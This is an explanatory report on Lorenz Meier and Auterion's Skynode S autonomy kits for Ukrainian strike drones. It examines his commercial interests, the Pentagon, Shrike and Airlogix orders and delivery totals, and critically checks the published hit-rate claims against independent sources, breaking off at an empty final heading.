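# Lorenz Meier on supplying Skynode drone autonomy kits to Ukraine

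## Lorenz Meier, Auterion and the Skynode kit

Lorenz Meier is a drone engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Auterion, a company that writes software for military drones and sells small computers to run it. Auterion is based in Arlington, Virginia, and has engineering offices in Munich and Zurich. One of its computers, Skynode S, lets a cheap attack drone keep steering towards a target after its pilot loses radio contact. Ukrainian forces were already using it in combat when Auterion announced it in June 2024, and Western governments have since ordered tens of thousands more for them. Many of the published figures about these computers come from Meier or his company, so his history and commercial position matter when judging them.

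### From a student project to a defence company

In 2008, while studying for a master's degree at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, Meier set out to make a small aircraft fly itself by computer vision, using software that interprets camera images. He was unimpressed by existing systems and built his own. Most systems of the time did not even use the cheap motion sensors found in smartphones, according to Juskalian (2017) in *Lorenz Meier*, a profile for MIT Technology Review's list of innovators under 35. *Pixhawk launch new website for opensource vision based MAV autopilot* (sUAS News, 2010) describes a one-person scholarship project that grew within six months into a team of 8 to 14 students a semester. According to Auterion's own history, the team won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for very small aircraft in 2009. The team then released its software as open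 source, so anyone may use and change the code.

Pixhawk was first the name of the student team and later of the flight controller it designed, the circuit board that reads a drone's sensors and drives its motors. MAVLink is the format in which a drone and its ground station exchange messages. PX4 is the autopilot software. The team threw away three years of hardware and code in 2011 to write it, and needed two more years to reach a stable release. Juskalian reported that Intel, Qualcomm, Sony and GoPro had adopted PX4 by 2017.

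Meier told Unmanned Systems Technology (2016) that "many people have participated" in PX4 and related projects and that the work took far more years of labour than one person could give, though articles often call him their creator. Since 2014 the Dronecode Foundation, a non-profit within the Linux Foundation, has looked after the projects. Meier is its chairman, according to his 2026 conference biography on Sched.

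Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in 2017, the year Meier received his doctorate. According to Auterion, users of the free PX4 software increasingly wanted the reliability of a finished product, and contributors left gaps in the software because each worked on their own area of interest. Auterion would maintain PX4 and sell a supported version, AuterionOS.

Lunden (2025), in *Auterion Raises $130M on a Valuation ‘North of $600M’*, describes a start-up that raised $10 million in 2018 to build operating systems for commercial drones and weaken the Chinese manufacturer DJI's hold on that market. It also hired several people from DJI. (Sartori no longer has an active role.) After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the company "began to emphasize defense", according to Washington Technology's *Auterion closes $130M Series B round to expand drone software* (2025). The same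 article says Auterion started as a developer of delivery drones, which does not fit well with the other accounts, though all of them describe the early business as civilian.

Meier's description of the company has also changed. In *Auterion’s Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming* (Magill, 2024), an interview with the trade site DroneLife, he said, "We're a commercial company." Less than two years later, in *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026), he called the product "the operating system for warfare".

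### What Meier stands to gain

Meier runs the company that sells the kits, and its orders grow when governments believe the kits work. In September 2025 Auterion raised $130 million in a round led by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners. Auterion (2025) disclosed that $25 million of this was "non-dilutive", meaning the provider received no shares, and that an office of the US Department of War (the Pentagon) backed that part. The Pentagon therefore pays for strike kits and also backs some of the funding of the company that makes them. Bloomberg Law's *Auterion Raises $130 Million, Aims to Be Microsoft for Drones* (2025) reports that Meier put the company's value at "north of" $600 million but declined to give the terms.

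Two months later the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall bought a stake in Auterion. Meier called it "significant" without giving its size. Inverardi and Murray reported for Reuters that it was too small to block company decisions, and Meier said it would not lead to a takeover. He also said closer ties with Rheinmetall could help Auterion win contracts.

It is hard to judge in general how far these interests colour what Meier says, but the news site DroneXL (2026) compared one of his essays with the procurement records. In the essay, dated 1 July 2026, he argued that the American, German and Ukrainian governments now all order attack drones through repeated competitions, and that lasting value is moving from the aircraft to the software. The dates and sums matched, apart from some tidying, as Meier treated a Ukrainian tender for long-range drones as under way when the government had only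 promised it. The essay left out Auterion's own position. The company had won a production order in the American competition, Rheinmetall was one of Germany's three suppliers, and Auterion co-owned a venture building strike drones for Ukraine. Meier was therefore accurate but selective about public contracts, which anyone can check. Combat results are much harder for an outsider to check.

### Why an FPV drone loses its pilot

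An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft whose pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Ukraine and Russia use huge numbers of them as cheap guided weapons. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and if either signal fails, the pilot can't see where the drone is going or can't steer it. Jamming is radio interference that cuts these signals, or the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position. When Skynode S launched, according to Breaking Defense's *Skynode S*, Ukraine was losing thousands of drones a week to electronic warfare, and even a brief interruption could be enough to lose one.

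The link tends to fail, and the pilot to lose the picture, as the drone closes in on its target. Meier told Magill that jammers in Ukraine are "somewhat local", with one "on every trench, every tank, every vehicle", so a drone attacking a tank is flying towards a source of interference and away from its pilot. Meier said these drones may operate more than a dozen miles from the pilot, and once they descend, trees, buildings or the curve of the Earth can also block the signal.

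That leaves a short stretch at the end of the flight when the pilot cannot see. Terminal guidance automatically steers the drone through that stretch towards a target that someone has already chosen.

### The computer and the aircraft

Skynode S is the hardware that runs Auterion's terminal guidance. Some drones carry a flight controller to keep them in the air and a separate "companion computer" for heavier computing such as image recognition. Skynode S combines the two in what Auterion calls "an all-in-one computer and flight controller". It is a smaller, cheaper version of the original 2020 Skynode, which Auterion designed for businesses that wanted to add drones to their ordinary work.

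Skynode is a component that other manufacturers build into their aircraft. It has no wings, rotors, battery or explosive charge, and does nothing on its own. Auterion supplies it for this purpose in a strike kit, which combines a Skynode with software, a camera and a radio. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*, Auterion's 33,000-kit contract with the Pentagon is for kits of this sort, which convert drones that a pilot would otherwise fly by hand.

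The Shrike is an example of how Auterion and drone makers divide the work. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company, designs and makes this FPV drone and had already sent it into combat without Auterion's help. Under a deal for 50,000 aircraft that Auterion (2026) announced in July, each Shrike carries a Skynode S computer and Auterion's strike software. The defence publisher Janes reports that the drone and Auterion's technology are combined in Germany. Its description of what the computer does is based on Auterion's account.

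Auterion's launch release compared the product's price to that of a smartphone. The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use* gave a "mid-three-digit dollar amount" and mentioned a special aid price for Ukraine. The Pentagon contract works out to more, roughly $1,500 a kit ($50 million divided by 33,000), though a kit contains more than the computer and the sum may cover other things.

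### One flight in four steps

Meier's description of an attack to Magill, and the press reports that agree with it, come down to this:

1. A pilot flies the drone out, steering by the video from its camera as with any FPV drone.
2. A person marks a target on the video picture, by tapping the screen, and switches the drone to terminal guidance.
3. The software follows the marked object in the camera's view and steers towards it, even if it moves.
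4. If the radio link fails, the drone continues towards the target without the pilot.

The fourth step depends on the second. "Once you have acquired the target," Meier said, jamming the video no longer stops the operation. Until then, the drone depends on its pilot much as an ordinary one does, so Auterion overstated what the procedure can do when it used the phrase "immunity to jamming" in its launch release. Meier also says the operator need not be a skilled FPV pilot, because the hardest part of the flying is automatic. That could matter a good deal to an army short of trained pilots.

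Meier compared Skynode's degree of automation, in remarks to The Decoder, to that of the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that guides itself after a soldier chooses the target. The comparison is partly a reassurance, since he was explaining that people, not the software, pick the targets. It also shows that the function is not new, because armies have long had weapons that follow a chosen target by themselves. By this comparison, Auterion's main contribution is a price low enough to put the function on a drone that flies only once.

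### One software layer for many manufacturers

Meier often explains his business through phones and personal computers, though he uses them to make different points. He told Magill that Auterion's technology was "just like Windows or Android", meaning that a civilian product can also serve an army. In *The Sky’s the Limit for Open-source Drone Tech*, an essay for the chip designer Arm, he wrote that his story "really kicked off when smartphones went mainstream". In the July 2026 essay, he wrote that governments now replace drones every two or three years, as people do their phones.

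Auterion's business is best compared to supplying an operating system. Meier said in a Rheinmetall press release, quoted by Janes, that drones will come in large quantities and "like computers and smartphones, they need a common operating system". A phone maker that installs Android does not have to write its own system, and Android apps run on phones from many companies. Similarly, drone manufacturers build the aircraft and take the software from Auterion. An army with drones from five suppliers can, in principle, operate them all together, with one person directing several at once. Auterion can also keep improving its product after delivery. It says, for example, that a software update will let the Shrikes coordinate with one another without new parts.

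In his July essay, as DroneXL summarises it, Meier draws a commercial lesson from Microsoft, which built the layer that every computer ran on, though never the best computer, and kept growing while the hardware came and went. He also criticises defence companies that control such a layer and sell their own drones, arguing that no sensible manufacturer would give its best work to a platform controlled by a rival.

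That criticism could now apply in part to Auterion itself. Meier told Biggs in July 2026 that Auterion always works with drone manufacturers and is not one itself, which is true in the narrow sense that its partners supply the airframes. But the company no longer sells only computers. It has set up a joint venture with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix that, according to Janes, builds drones on Airlogix airframes at its own factory near Munich. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), on the aviation site aero.de, reports series production of more than 5,000 long-range drones starting there in September. In November Auterion and SkyFall announced plans for another joint venture, to make Shrikes in Germany, according to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture* (2026), which cites Auterion's own statement. A manufacturer that competes with Airlogix,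 SkyFall or Rheinmetall might reasonably ask whether Auterion is still a neutral supplier.

Haye Kesteloo's objection in DroneXL goes further. He agrees with Meier that aircraft should be interchangeable, but thinks that an army that escapes dependence on one aircraft maker could end up depending on one software company, much as computer buyers did with Windows. He would rather have governments own the interface and let every vendor compete to implement it. He notes that the industry has come closest to this with MAVLink, which Meier gave away.

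## How many kits were promised and delivered

Meier's comparison with Microsoft and Kesteloo's worry about dependence both assume that Auterion's software will run on a great many drones. Meier's figures for Ukraine rose quickly, from "thousands" in July 2025 to 100,000 a year later. But some are for shipments and others for orders, and an early press report gave only a forecast.

### A forecast for early 2025

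In November 2024, the Wall Street Journal article *Killer Robots Are About to Fill Ukrainian Skies* (Marson and Michaels, 2024) reported that Kyiv would receive tens of thousands of Skynodes, which "should hit the battlefield early next year". Marson and Michaels interviewed Meier but did not attribute this number to him or name a buyer or contract. A Ukrainian competitor, Vyriy Drone, told them it would make several thousand drones with a similar autopilot, starting that month. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told them the open question was whether the technology would "exist in numbers to make an impact".

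Auterion did not supply tens of thousands of its systems to Ukraine in early 2025. Eight months after the Wall Street Journal article, Meier said the company had shipped thousands so far. The Journal may have been describing an early version of the order that the Pentagon eventually paid for, though neither the newspaper nor Auterion made that connection.

### The Pentagon's 33,000 kits

On 28 July 2025 Auterion (2025) announced that it would deliver 33,000 strike kits to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract. Meier said this increased the company's support "more than tenfold", so the earlier "thousands" of kits can have been no more than about 3,700, even if he was comparing the new total with the old one. That is less than a fifth of 20,000, the minimum for "tens of thousands".

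Meier had given the news to the Financial Times a day earlier. Citing that interview, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI drone kits under US defense deal* (2025) reports that the contract was worth "nearly $50 million" and was part of American security assistance. The contract was separate from the much larger drone deal that presidents Zelensky and Trump were then discussing.

In its own release, Auterion promised only to begin shipping the kits in 2025, so a single shipment that year would have kept the promise. Newspapers drawing on the interview, however, reported that all 33,000 kits would reach Ukraine by the end of 2025.

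Auterion ended up sending far more than that. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) reprints a release of 13 January 2026 in which Auterion said it had shipped "over 30,000" strike kits to Ukraine. The number seems to be the total to date, including kits sent before the Pentagon contract. So by then, about two weeks after the newspapers' deadline, Auterion had shipped most of the order, but probably not all of it. Meier first said in July 2026 that all 33,000 had been delivered.

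Although the order was large for Auterion, the kits would have equipped less than 1% of the small FPV drones Kyiv planned to buy in 2025. Hunder and Balmforth (2025), who covered the contract for Reuters, put that planned purchase at 4.5 million drones.

### Strike kits, not interceptors

Several outlets mistakenly reported that the kits were mainly for interceptors, drones that attack other drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* (2025) describes them as "designed primarily to equip interceptor drones" for use against the Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Khomenko (2025) wrote much the same in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine’s Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* for the news site United24, and estimated that the kits could bring down 23,000 to 26,000 enemy drones by multiplying 33,000 by an assumed success rate of 70–80%. The trade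 site Unmanned Airspace, citing United24, repeated the mistake in its headline, *US DoD to fund Ukraine purchase of AI-based C-UAS interceptor targeting systems*. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *FT* also refers to helping Ukraine "target Russia's drones".

The kits are for attack drones, which Hunder and Balmforth describe as "manually-piloted strike drones". They were probably confused with interceptors because Zelensky had set a goal that week of launching 1,000 interceptors a day, and several articles covered his plan and Auterion's contract together.

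Khomenko's estimate of enemy drones brought down has no basis, because interceptors were still a new line of work for the company when Biggs interviewed Meier in July 2026, after Meier had declared the Pentagon order complete. Skynode S may well be able to guide an interceptor, and Meier told The Decoder in 2024 that it might soon do so.

### Fifty thousand Shrikes

The largest single order became public on 12 July 2026, when Bryan-Low (2026) reported it for Reuters in *Germany funds 50,000 strike drones for Ukraine, source says*. Meier confirmed the number of Shrikes and a value of about €90 million, but said only that a European country was paying. In his own account, published the same day as *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry*, he wrote that "our production is largely done" and that only shipping remained.

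"Our production" could refer to the Skynode computers or to finished aircraft. Finished aircraft seems more likely, because further on Meier describes production for the whole contract as nearly complete. Either way, very few of the drones had arrived. Auterion announced on 13 July that deliveries had started that week and would finish over the coming months, and Meier told Reuters that the remaining drones would ship before the end of the year.

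Meier also wrote that he could find no report of a bigger single deal, and that nobody else in the Western world worked at this volume. Bryan-Low notes that Britain had promised Ukraine 150,000 drones for the same year. That government pledge may cover many contracts, so it doesn't directly contradict Meier, but it makes the Shrike order look less exceptional. So does the rate at which Ukraine uses drones. Reuters reported thousands of strikes a day, and at 2,000 a day, 50,000 drones would last 25 days.

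### The claim of 100,000

In the same essay, Meier wrote that Auterion "will help deliver 100,000 drones to Ukraine this year", with several manufacturers and Western governments involved. A later heading describes the 100,000 as "on contract", a weaker claim. By the end of July, in his interview with Biggs, the figure for the year had become "more than 100,000 systems".

The last of the three orders Meier named for Ukraine is for long-range drones from Auterion's joint venture with Airlogix. In February, Rozouvan (2026) reported for Janes in *Auterion, Airlogix to produce 5,000 UASs annually* that the partners planned to build more than 5,000 a year and that the German defence ministry would coordinate delivery. By September, according to *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los*, they had built the first few and expected to complete the German government's order in mid-2027.

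| Order | Number | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon strike kits | 33,000 | Mostly shipped by mid-January 2026; all delivered by July 2026, according to Meier |
| SkyFall Shrikes | 50,000 | Deliveries began in July 2026 |
| Airlogix long-range drones | More than 5,000 | First aircraft built by September 2026; completion due in mid-2027 |
| Total | About 88,000 | |

That leaves about 12,000 unexplained. Auterion may have smaller orders that it has not announced, and there is some sign of them. A company representative told Breaking Defense (*Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs*) that about 40,000 units had gone to Ukraine before the Shrike deal, which is 7,000 more than the Pentagon bought. Adding those 7,000 brings the total to 95,000.

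The 7,000 are hard to square with what Meier said in 2025. If Auterion had shipped all of them before the Pentagon contract, that contract would have been less than five times the size of everything before it (33,000 divided by 7,000 is 4.7), and "more than tenfold" would be false. Both statements can be true if at least 3,300 of the 7,000 went out later, under other contracts. It's also possible that the representative rounded up from about 37,000, in which case there is little left to explain. (The article also has the Shrike order as "more than double" the earlier 40,000, which 50,000 is not. It would more than double the running total, from 40,000 to 90,000, and that is probably what the company meant.)

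The bigger difficulty is fitting the 100,000 into "this year". If over 30,000 kits had shipped by 13 January and no more than 7,000 of those were for other orders, then at least 23,000 of the Pentagon's kits had already shipped, leaving at most 10,000 for the rest of 2026. Even with all the Shrikes and every Airlogix drone, including those due in 2027, the three orders would add up to only about 65,000 deliveries after that date. The 100,000 makes much more sense as a rough total of everything Auterion had delivered or had on order over a longer period. A third of that total is kits, although both Meier and Reuters counted them as drones.

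### Handover and a German factory

On 20 November 2026 Meier said that SkyFall and Auterion had delivered more than 50,000 drones with terminal guidance to Ukrainian units, according to CPM Defence Network. If these are the Shrikes ordered in July, the companies delivered them in about 130 days, or roughly 385 a day, and finished before the end of the year, as Meier had told Reuters they would. He did not explain the "more than", which could mean that a further order had begun or could be loose phrasing.

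He was speaking at a German-Ukrainian economic forum, at the signing of the joint venture agreement with SkyFall, attended by Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the Ukrainian prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi. The new factory would first make Shrikes, out of range of Russian air strikes, and later interceptors and longer-range drones. It is so far a declared intention, and the partners have not disclosed where it will be, when it will open or how many drones it will make, according to EconoTimes' *SkyFall, Auterion Plan German Drone Factory To Supply Ukraine* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed industry source said Germany would help pay for the factory and commit to ordering drones from it, with support of at least €100 million. Neither the government nor the companies have published a figure, so the factory does not yet add to the number of drones promised.

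### What each unit costs

The Decoder reported a "mid-three-digit" price for Skynode S in 2024. If that meant $400 to $600, the Pentagon's price of $1,515 a kit is around three times as high. The earlier price was for the computer alone, so the difference doesn't show that Auterion charged more.

The Shrike order comes to €1,800 per aircraft (€90 million divided by 50,000), or about $2,050. Meier says this includes ground control stations and programme overhead but not the warhead. If the Skynode kit in each Shrike costs what the Pentagon paid, about $535 is left for everything else. Meier says the cheapest hand-flown Ukrainian drones cost $400, also without a warhead, so the prices in the two contracts are at least compatible.

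By a rough test based on his own figures, a drone that costs five times as much as the cheapest kind has to hit about five times as often to give the same number of hits for the money. The real threshold is lower because each flight also uses a warhead and the crew's time, whatever the drone's price.

Meier prefers to compare the Shrike with Western precision weapons, which he says cost "six or seven figures per shot", or 30 to 60 times as much. His multiplication is off, and the error understates his own case. Sixty times the Shrike's $2,050 price is $123,000, barely six figures, and a million-dollar missile costs nearly 500 times as much as a Shrike.

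Industry sources put the Airlogix order at about €300 million, which works out at up to €60,000 per drone. The larger of the two models can fly up to 1,500 kilometres.

A company representative told Breaking Defense that Auterion would receive $100 million in revenue from the Shrike deal, nearly the contract's full value. Auterion holds the contract and carries it out jointly with SkyFall, so presumably much of that money goes to SkyFall for the aircraft.

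### Who confirms the figures

The detail with the strongest outside confirmation is who paid for the Shrikes. An unnamed source told Reuters that Germany did, and SkyFall confirmed German involvement without giving details. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) also cites a defence source saying Germany paid, though this may be the same person who spoke to Reuters. Both countries' defence ministries declined to comment, with Germany's citing operational security.

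The evidence for the numbers delivered is much weaker. The Shrike figures come from Auterion and SkyFall, which both sell the product. The figures for the Pentagon kits come from Auterion alone, and the press coverage relies on its release or on Meier's interview, without citing a contract notice or any American or Ukrainian record of receipt. Reports in the Ukrainian press don't add an independent source. InternetUA's *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026) repeats the November figure from Ukrinform, Ukraine's national news agency, which got it from Auterion.

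The Pentagon keeps records of this kind. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Army's Processes for Providing Supplies and Equipment* (2025) examined seven Army contracts for Ukraine, worth $1.9 billion, and found adequate procedures in all seven for receiving and accounting for goods before they went to Ukraine. It also found that some ammunition arrived as much as 18 months late, so a signed contract can be a poor guide to what has been delivered. The sample came from contracts awarded by April 2024, more than a year before Auterion announced its own, so the audit does not cover the strike kits. A similar check on the kits would show that the American government had accepted them, but not that they had reached a Ukrainian unit.

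Still, Meier would be taking a considerable risk if he invented these totals. The Pentagon, the German government and SkyFall all know roughly what they paid for or shipped, and Auterion wants more business from each of them. The order sizes and the broad scale of deliveries are probably right. The exact totals, and any claims that an order is complete, are much less reliable.

### From delivery to use

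Before a delivered kit can be used in an attack, a manufacturer has to install it in an aircraft, and the finished drone needs a warhead, a unit to fly it and a crew who know the system. Some kits will sit in storage, and others will break or be used for training. Even on a combat flight, a pilot with a good radio link might steer by hand to the target without switching on the terminal guidance.

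The Shrikes don't need the first of these steps because they arrive complete. In November, Meier went a little further than in his earlier statements. He said the drones had gone to Ukrainian units, whereas in July he had told Reuters that the first ones had gone to Ukraine's government. He added that these units rely on the drones every week, but he didn't give a number of flights.

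## What Meier says about results in combat, and what others report

Neither Meier nor Auterion appears to have published how many Skynode drones Ukrainian crews have launched and how many of them hit. In 2024 they claimed hit rates of more than 90% and even 100%, without giving the counts behind them. By 2026 Meier was arguing that buyers should pay for results, but he no longer gave a rate. Reporters have described Skynode working in combat, and there is decent evidence that this kind of guidance raises hit rates, but how much Skynode raises them is not publicly known.

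### The figures of June 2024

When Auterion (2024) launched Skynode S on 27 June, it said the product was "boosting success rates from 20% to over 90%". The company did not define success or say how many flights it counted. It mentioned both hundreds of test flights and successful attacks by Ukrainian customers, so the 90% figure could come from tests, combat or both.

Auterion also called the software "immune" to jamming, without qualification. In a second version of the release on its website, dated a day later, Auterion (2024) left out both percentages and claimed only "unprecedented accuracy and success rates". It also limited the claim of immunity to the "terminal approach phase", which describes the product much more accurately. Auterion did not explain the changes. It may have been unable to support the figures, or a customer may have objected to publishing them.

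More than a year later, DroneXL's *33,000 AI Drone Kits Supercharge Ukraine’s Battlefield Edge* (2025) still credited the kits with "up to 90% hit probability", even under heavy jamming, and gave no source for the number.

Meier gave a still higher figure in 2024. The Decoder reported him as saying that the guided drones hit their targets 100% of the time in their first deployments in Ukraine, compared with 20–40% for manually controlled drones. He did not expect the rate to stay that high, but he expected it to remain well above the manual rate. Another copy of the article at The Decoder attributes the 100% to "tests" in its key points, so the figure may not come entirely from combat.

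Meier was right to expect a fall, because a perfect score from a few flights is weak evidence of a drone's true hit rate. A drone that hits 80% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of hitting ten times in a row, so if Auterion's first deployments amounted to ten flights (the real number is not public), a 100% record would be consistent with a true rate of 80%. The first users of a new weapon may also get unusual help from the manufacturer and choose easy targets.

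The size of the improvement depends as much on the hit rate assumed for manual drones as on the headline figure of 90%. Auterion's launch release used 20% for manual drones, the bottom of the range Meier gave The Decoder. A rise from 20% to 90% multiplies the number of hits by 4.5, but a rise from 40% to 90% multiplies it by only 2.25.

### From percentages to "combat-proven"

By September 2024 Meier had told Magill that Skynode S "is not just combat-tested, it's combat-proven". He gave no figure and said he could not give precise details of its use. Defense Advancement carried a similar statement from Auterion, which said the product had reached "TRL-9" after test flights and front-line attacks. TRL stands for technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9. Level 9 means that the finished system has worked in real operations, but a weapon can reach it and still miss often.

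The secrecy is reasonable, since Russian forces would like to know when the guidance fails. But it also spares a seller awkward questions, and outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy the Ukrainian army asked for.

Auterion's language on jamming also became more careful. In July 2025, The Kyiv Independent reported that Meier described the kits as capable of following moving targets from up to a kilometre away and of "resisting jamming", a weaker claim than immunity because it allows for some failures.

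In his July 2026 essay on the Shrike order, Meier based his sales argument on results. "What you pay for is the effect on the target, not the airframe," he wrote, adding that a cheap drone that misses is wasted money. He described terminal guidance as the difference between "50,000 airframes and 50,000 effects". This is probably just a slogan, since read literally it means that every drone hits, which he had not expected even in 2024. A buyer who accepts his argument needs to know how often the drones hit, but Meier did not give a hit rate. Biggs did not report one either from his interview with Meier later that month, although Meier gave him figures for orders.

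### An ammunition truck in spring 2024

The best public account of Skynode in combat comes from Marson and Michaels in the Wall Street Journal. In the spring of 2024, in a dugout at the front, a Ukrainian navigator selected a Russian ammunition truck by tapping it on a tablet. The pilot switched to autopilot, and a computer designed by Auterion steered the drone the last few hundred yards into the truck. The crew watched the smoke through a second drone's camera.

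The strike took place before the June launch, so it supports Auterion's statement that Ukrainians were already using the technology in combat. The article does not make clear whether the reporters were in the dugout, watched a recording or relied on the crew's account. They describe one successful attack and do not say how many attempts the crew had made before it. They also mention a pilot who found striking targets this way so easy that it was boring, but he said this to Auterion, which presumably told the reporters.

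Katsimon (2025), in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*, also reports that Ukrainian drones with Auterion's software were in combat. The article draws on the Financial Times interview with Meier, so it may not be independent confirmation.

### Hit rates for other drones

Pilots told Marson and Michaels that about one in five FPV drones hit its target, depending on the pilot's skill, which matches the 20% in Auterion's launch release. Other estimates of manual flying vary widely. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate had fallen to 30–50%.

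The widest set of interviews is in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar drew on dozens of conversations with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators told her that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that very skilled operators usually reach 30–50%. Much of the disagreement over manual flying could therefore come from people having pilots of different skill levels in mind.

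Bondar reports that automatic guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed with these figures. Their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements would be, because some of them sell such systems and people in the same small industry may be repeating a number they have all heard. Bondar also writes that hitting a target often takes one or two guided drones, compared with eight or nine manual ones. This may be the same estimate in another form, because a 12% hit rate means about eight launches per hit.

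The study supports Meier's general claim that guidance helps pilots, and helps weaker ones most. Its figures suggest that an average pilot would hit at least 3.5 times as often with guidance, but a very skilled one perhaps only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often. Bondar describes several Ukrainian guidance systems but does not mention Auterion or its products, so the study offers no direct evidence about Skynode.

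Individual manufacturers tend to give higher rates. Oleksiy Babenko, the founder of Vyriy Drone, told Marson and Michaels that his company's drones succeed about nine times in ten "once autopilot is engaged". According to DroneXL (2026), a sales pamphlet obtained by the New York Times claims a direct-hit rate above 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant, gives a lower figure for the HF-1, a drone from the German company Helsing. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), he says it did poorly at first but has now hit more than 50% of targets around Pokrovsk.

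| Drone or guidance system | Hit rate | Who gave it | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynode S | Over 90% | Auterion | Not stated |
| Skynode S | 100% | Meier, in The Decoder | First deployments, number not stated |
| Vyriy autopilot | About 90% | Its maker, in Marson and Michaels | Flights on which the autopilot took over |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet, in DroneXL | Not stated |
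| Ukrainian systems in general | 70–80% | Soldiers and manufacturers, in CSIS | Not clearly stated |
| Helsing HF-1 | Over 50% | A sergeant, in DW | Targets near Pokrovsk |

Only the first two rows concern Skynode, and both figures come from the seller. The one figure from a named soldier is the lowest in the table, though he was talking about a different aircraft.

### Hits out of how many?

These percentages are hard to compare because Babenko's nine in ten applies only "once autopilot is engaged." He told the Journal that Russian jamming had recently been cutting the video his pilots need to reach the strike zone. A drone lost that way never engages its autopilot, so his figure excludes it.

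In an invented example, a unit launches 100 guided drones. Forty never reach the point where guidance starts, because of jamming, faults, bad weather or a lack of targets. Of the other 60, 54 hit, or 90%. The manufacturer could truthfully report a hit rate of 90% and the unit a rate of 54%. Even with perfect guidance, the unit's rate would be only 60%.

In the invented example, suppose the unit also launches 100 manual drones, of which 60 get equally close and 20 hit. Guidance has then raised the hit rate per launch from 20% to 54%. A seller who compared 20% with 90% would be using the rate per launch for the manual drones and the rate per final approach for the guided ones. Auterion may not have done this in its release. But the pilots' one in five seems to be a share of all drones flown, and a rate above 90% is much easier to believe for the final approach alone. If Auterion's figure was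 per launch, more than 90 of every 100 drones must have made it through the earlier part of the flight.

The choice also affects Meier's argument about paying for effect. The cheapest manual drones cost $400 each without a warhead, or $2,000 per hit at a 20% hit rate. The $2,050 Shrikes cost about $2,280 per hit at 90%, so they are slightly more expensive even on Auterion's best published figures. But the cheap drones need five flights per hit, and each flight also uses a warhead and the crew's time. If these add more than about $70 per flight, the Shrike costs less per hit. At the invented 54%, they would have to add more than about $570. Meier's argument could well hold in both cases, but it depends heavily on a number he has not given.

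What counts as a hit varies too. Bondar notes that Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily its weakest point. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a Bumblebee that lost contact with its crew, continued and exploded against the outside wall of a building that human pilots had failed to hit. The crew did not know whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers, but expected them to abandon the position. That attack counts as a hit and may have been a military success, though it may have destroyed very little. Meier's "effect on the target" could mean any of these outcomes.

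### The Shrike's earlier record

In its July 2026 announcement of the order for 50,000 Shrikes, Auterion said the drone had helped destroy Russian equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It listed a Mi-8 helicopter, a TOS-1A rocket launcher, armoured vehicles, artillery and electronic warfare systems among the confirmed targets.

None of this is evidence that Skynode works. Deliveries of Shrikes with Skynode under the contract began that same week, so the list covers what the aircraft had done before then. An Auterion representative told Rozouvan that Skynode turns each Shrike "from a manually flown FPV" into a precision-guided weapon, which suggests that pilots had made the earlier attacks by hand. If anything, the list shows that good pilots could already destroy valuable targets with the Shrike without Skynode. The list also leaves out misses, so it can't be used to calculate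 a hit rate even for manually flown Shrikes.

A fair test of the combination would use attacks by Shrikes delivered since July. Auterion and SkyFall do not appear to have published any results from such attacks.

### The spread of AI guidance

How widely Ukraine uses this technology has changed rapidly, according to reports from 2025 and 2026. Bondar found that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that in 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that neither side was yet using AI drones on a large scale.

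A year later, the defence journalist David Axe described a very different situation in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). He dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range winged drones. He contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team disillusioned in early 2025, partly because ordinary FPV drones were so easy to jam. Axe thinks automatic guidance has since "largely solved" that problem.

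Auterion shipped most of the Pentagon's kits during this period, so Skynode probably contributed to the change. But the best-documented strikes involve a competing drone, the Hornet, made by Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Axe pictures one just before it hits a Russian van. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the same $6,000 aircraft and a video from Ukraine's Azov Brigade, published in April 2026, of one hitting a truck. The Hornet's success makes Meier's claims for automatic guidance more believable, but it doesn't show that Skynode works equally well on a much smaller FPV drone.

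### Trials and unit records

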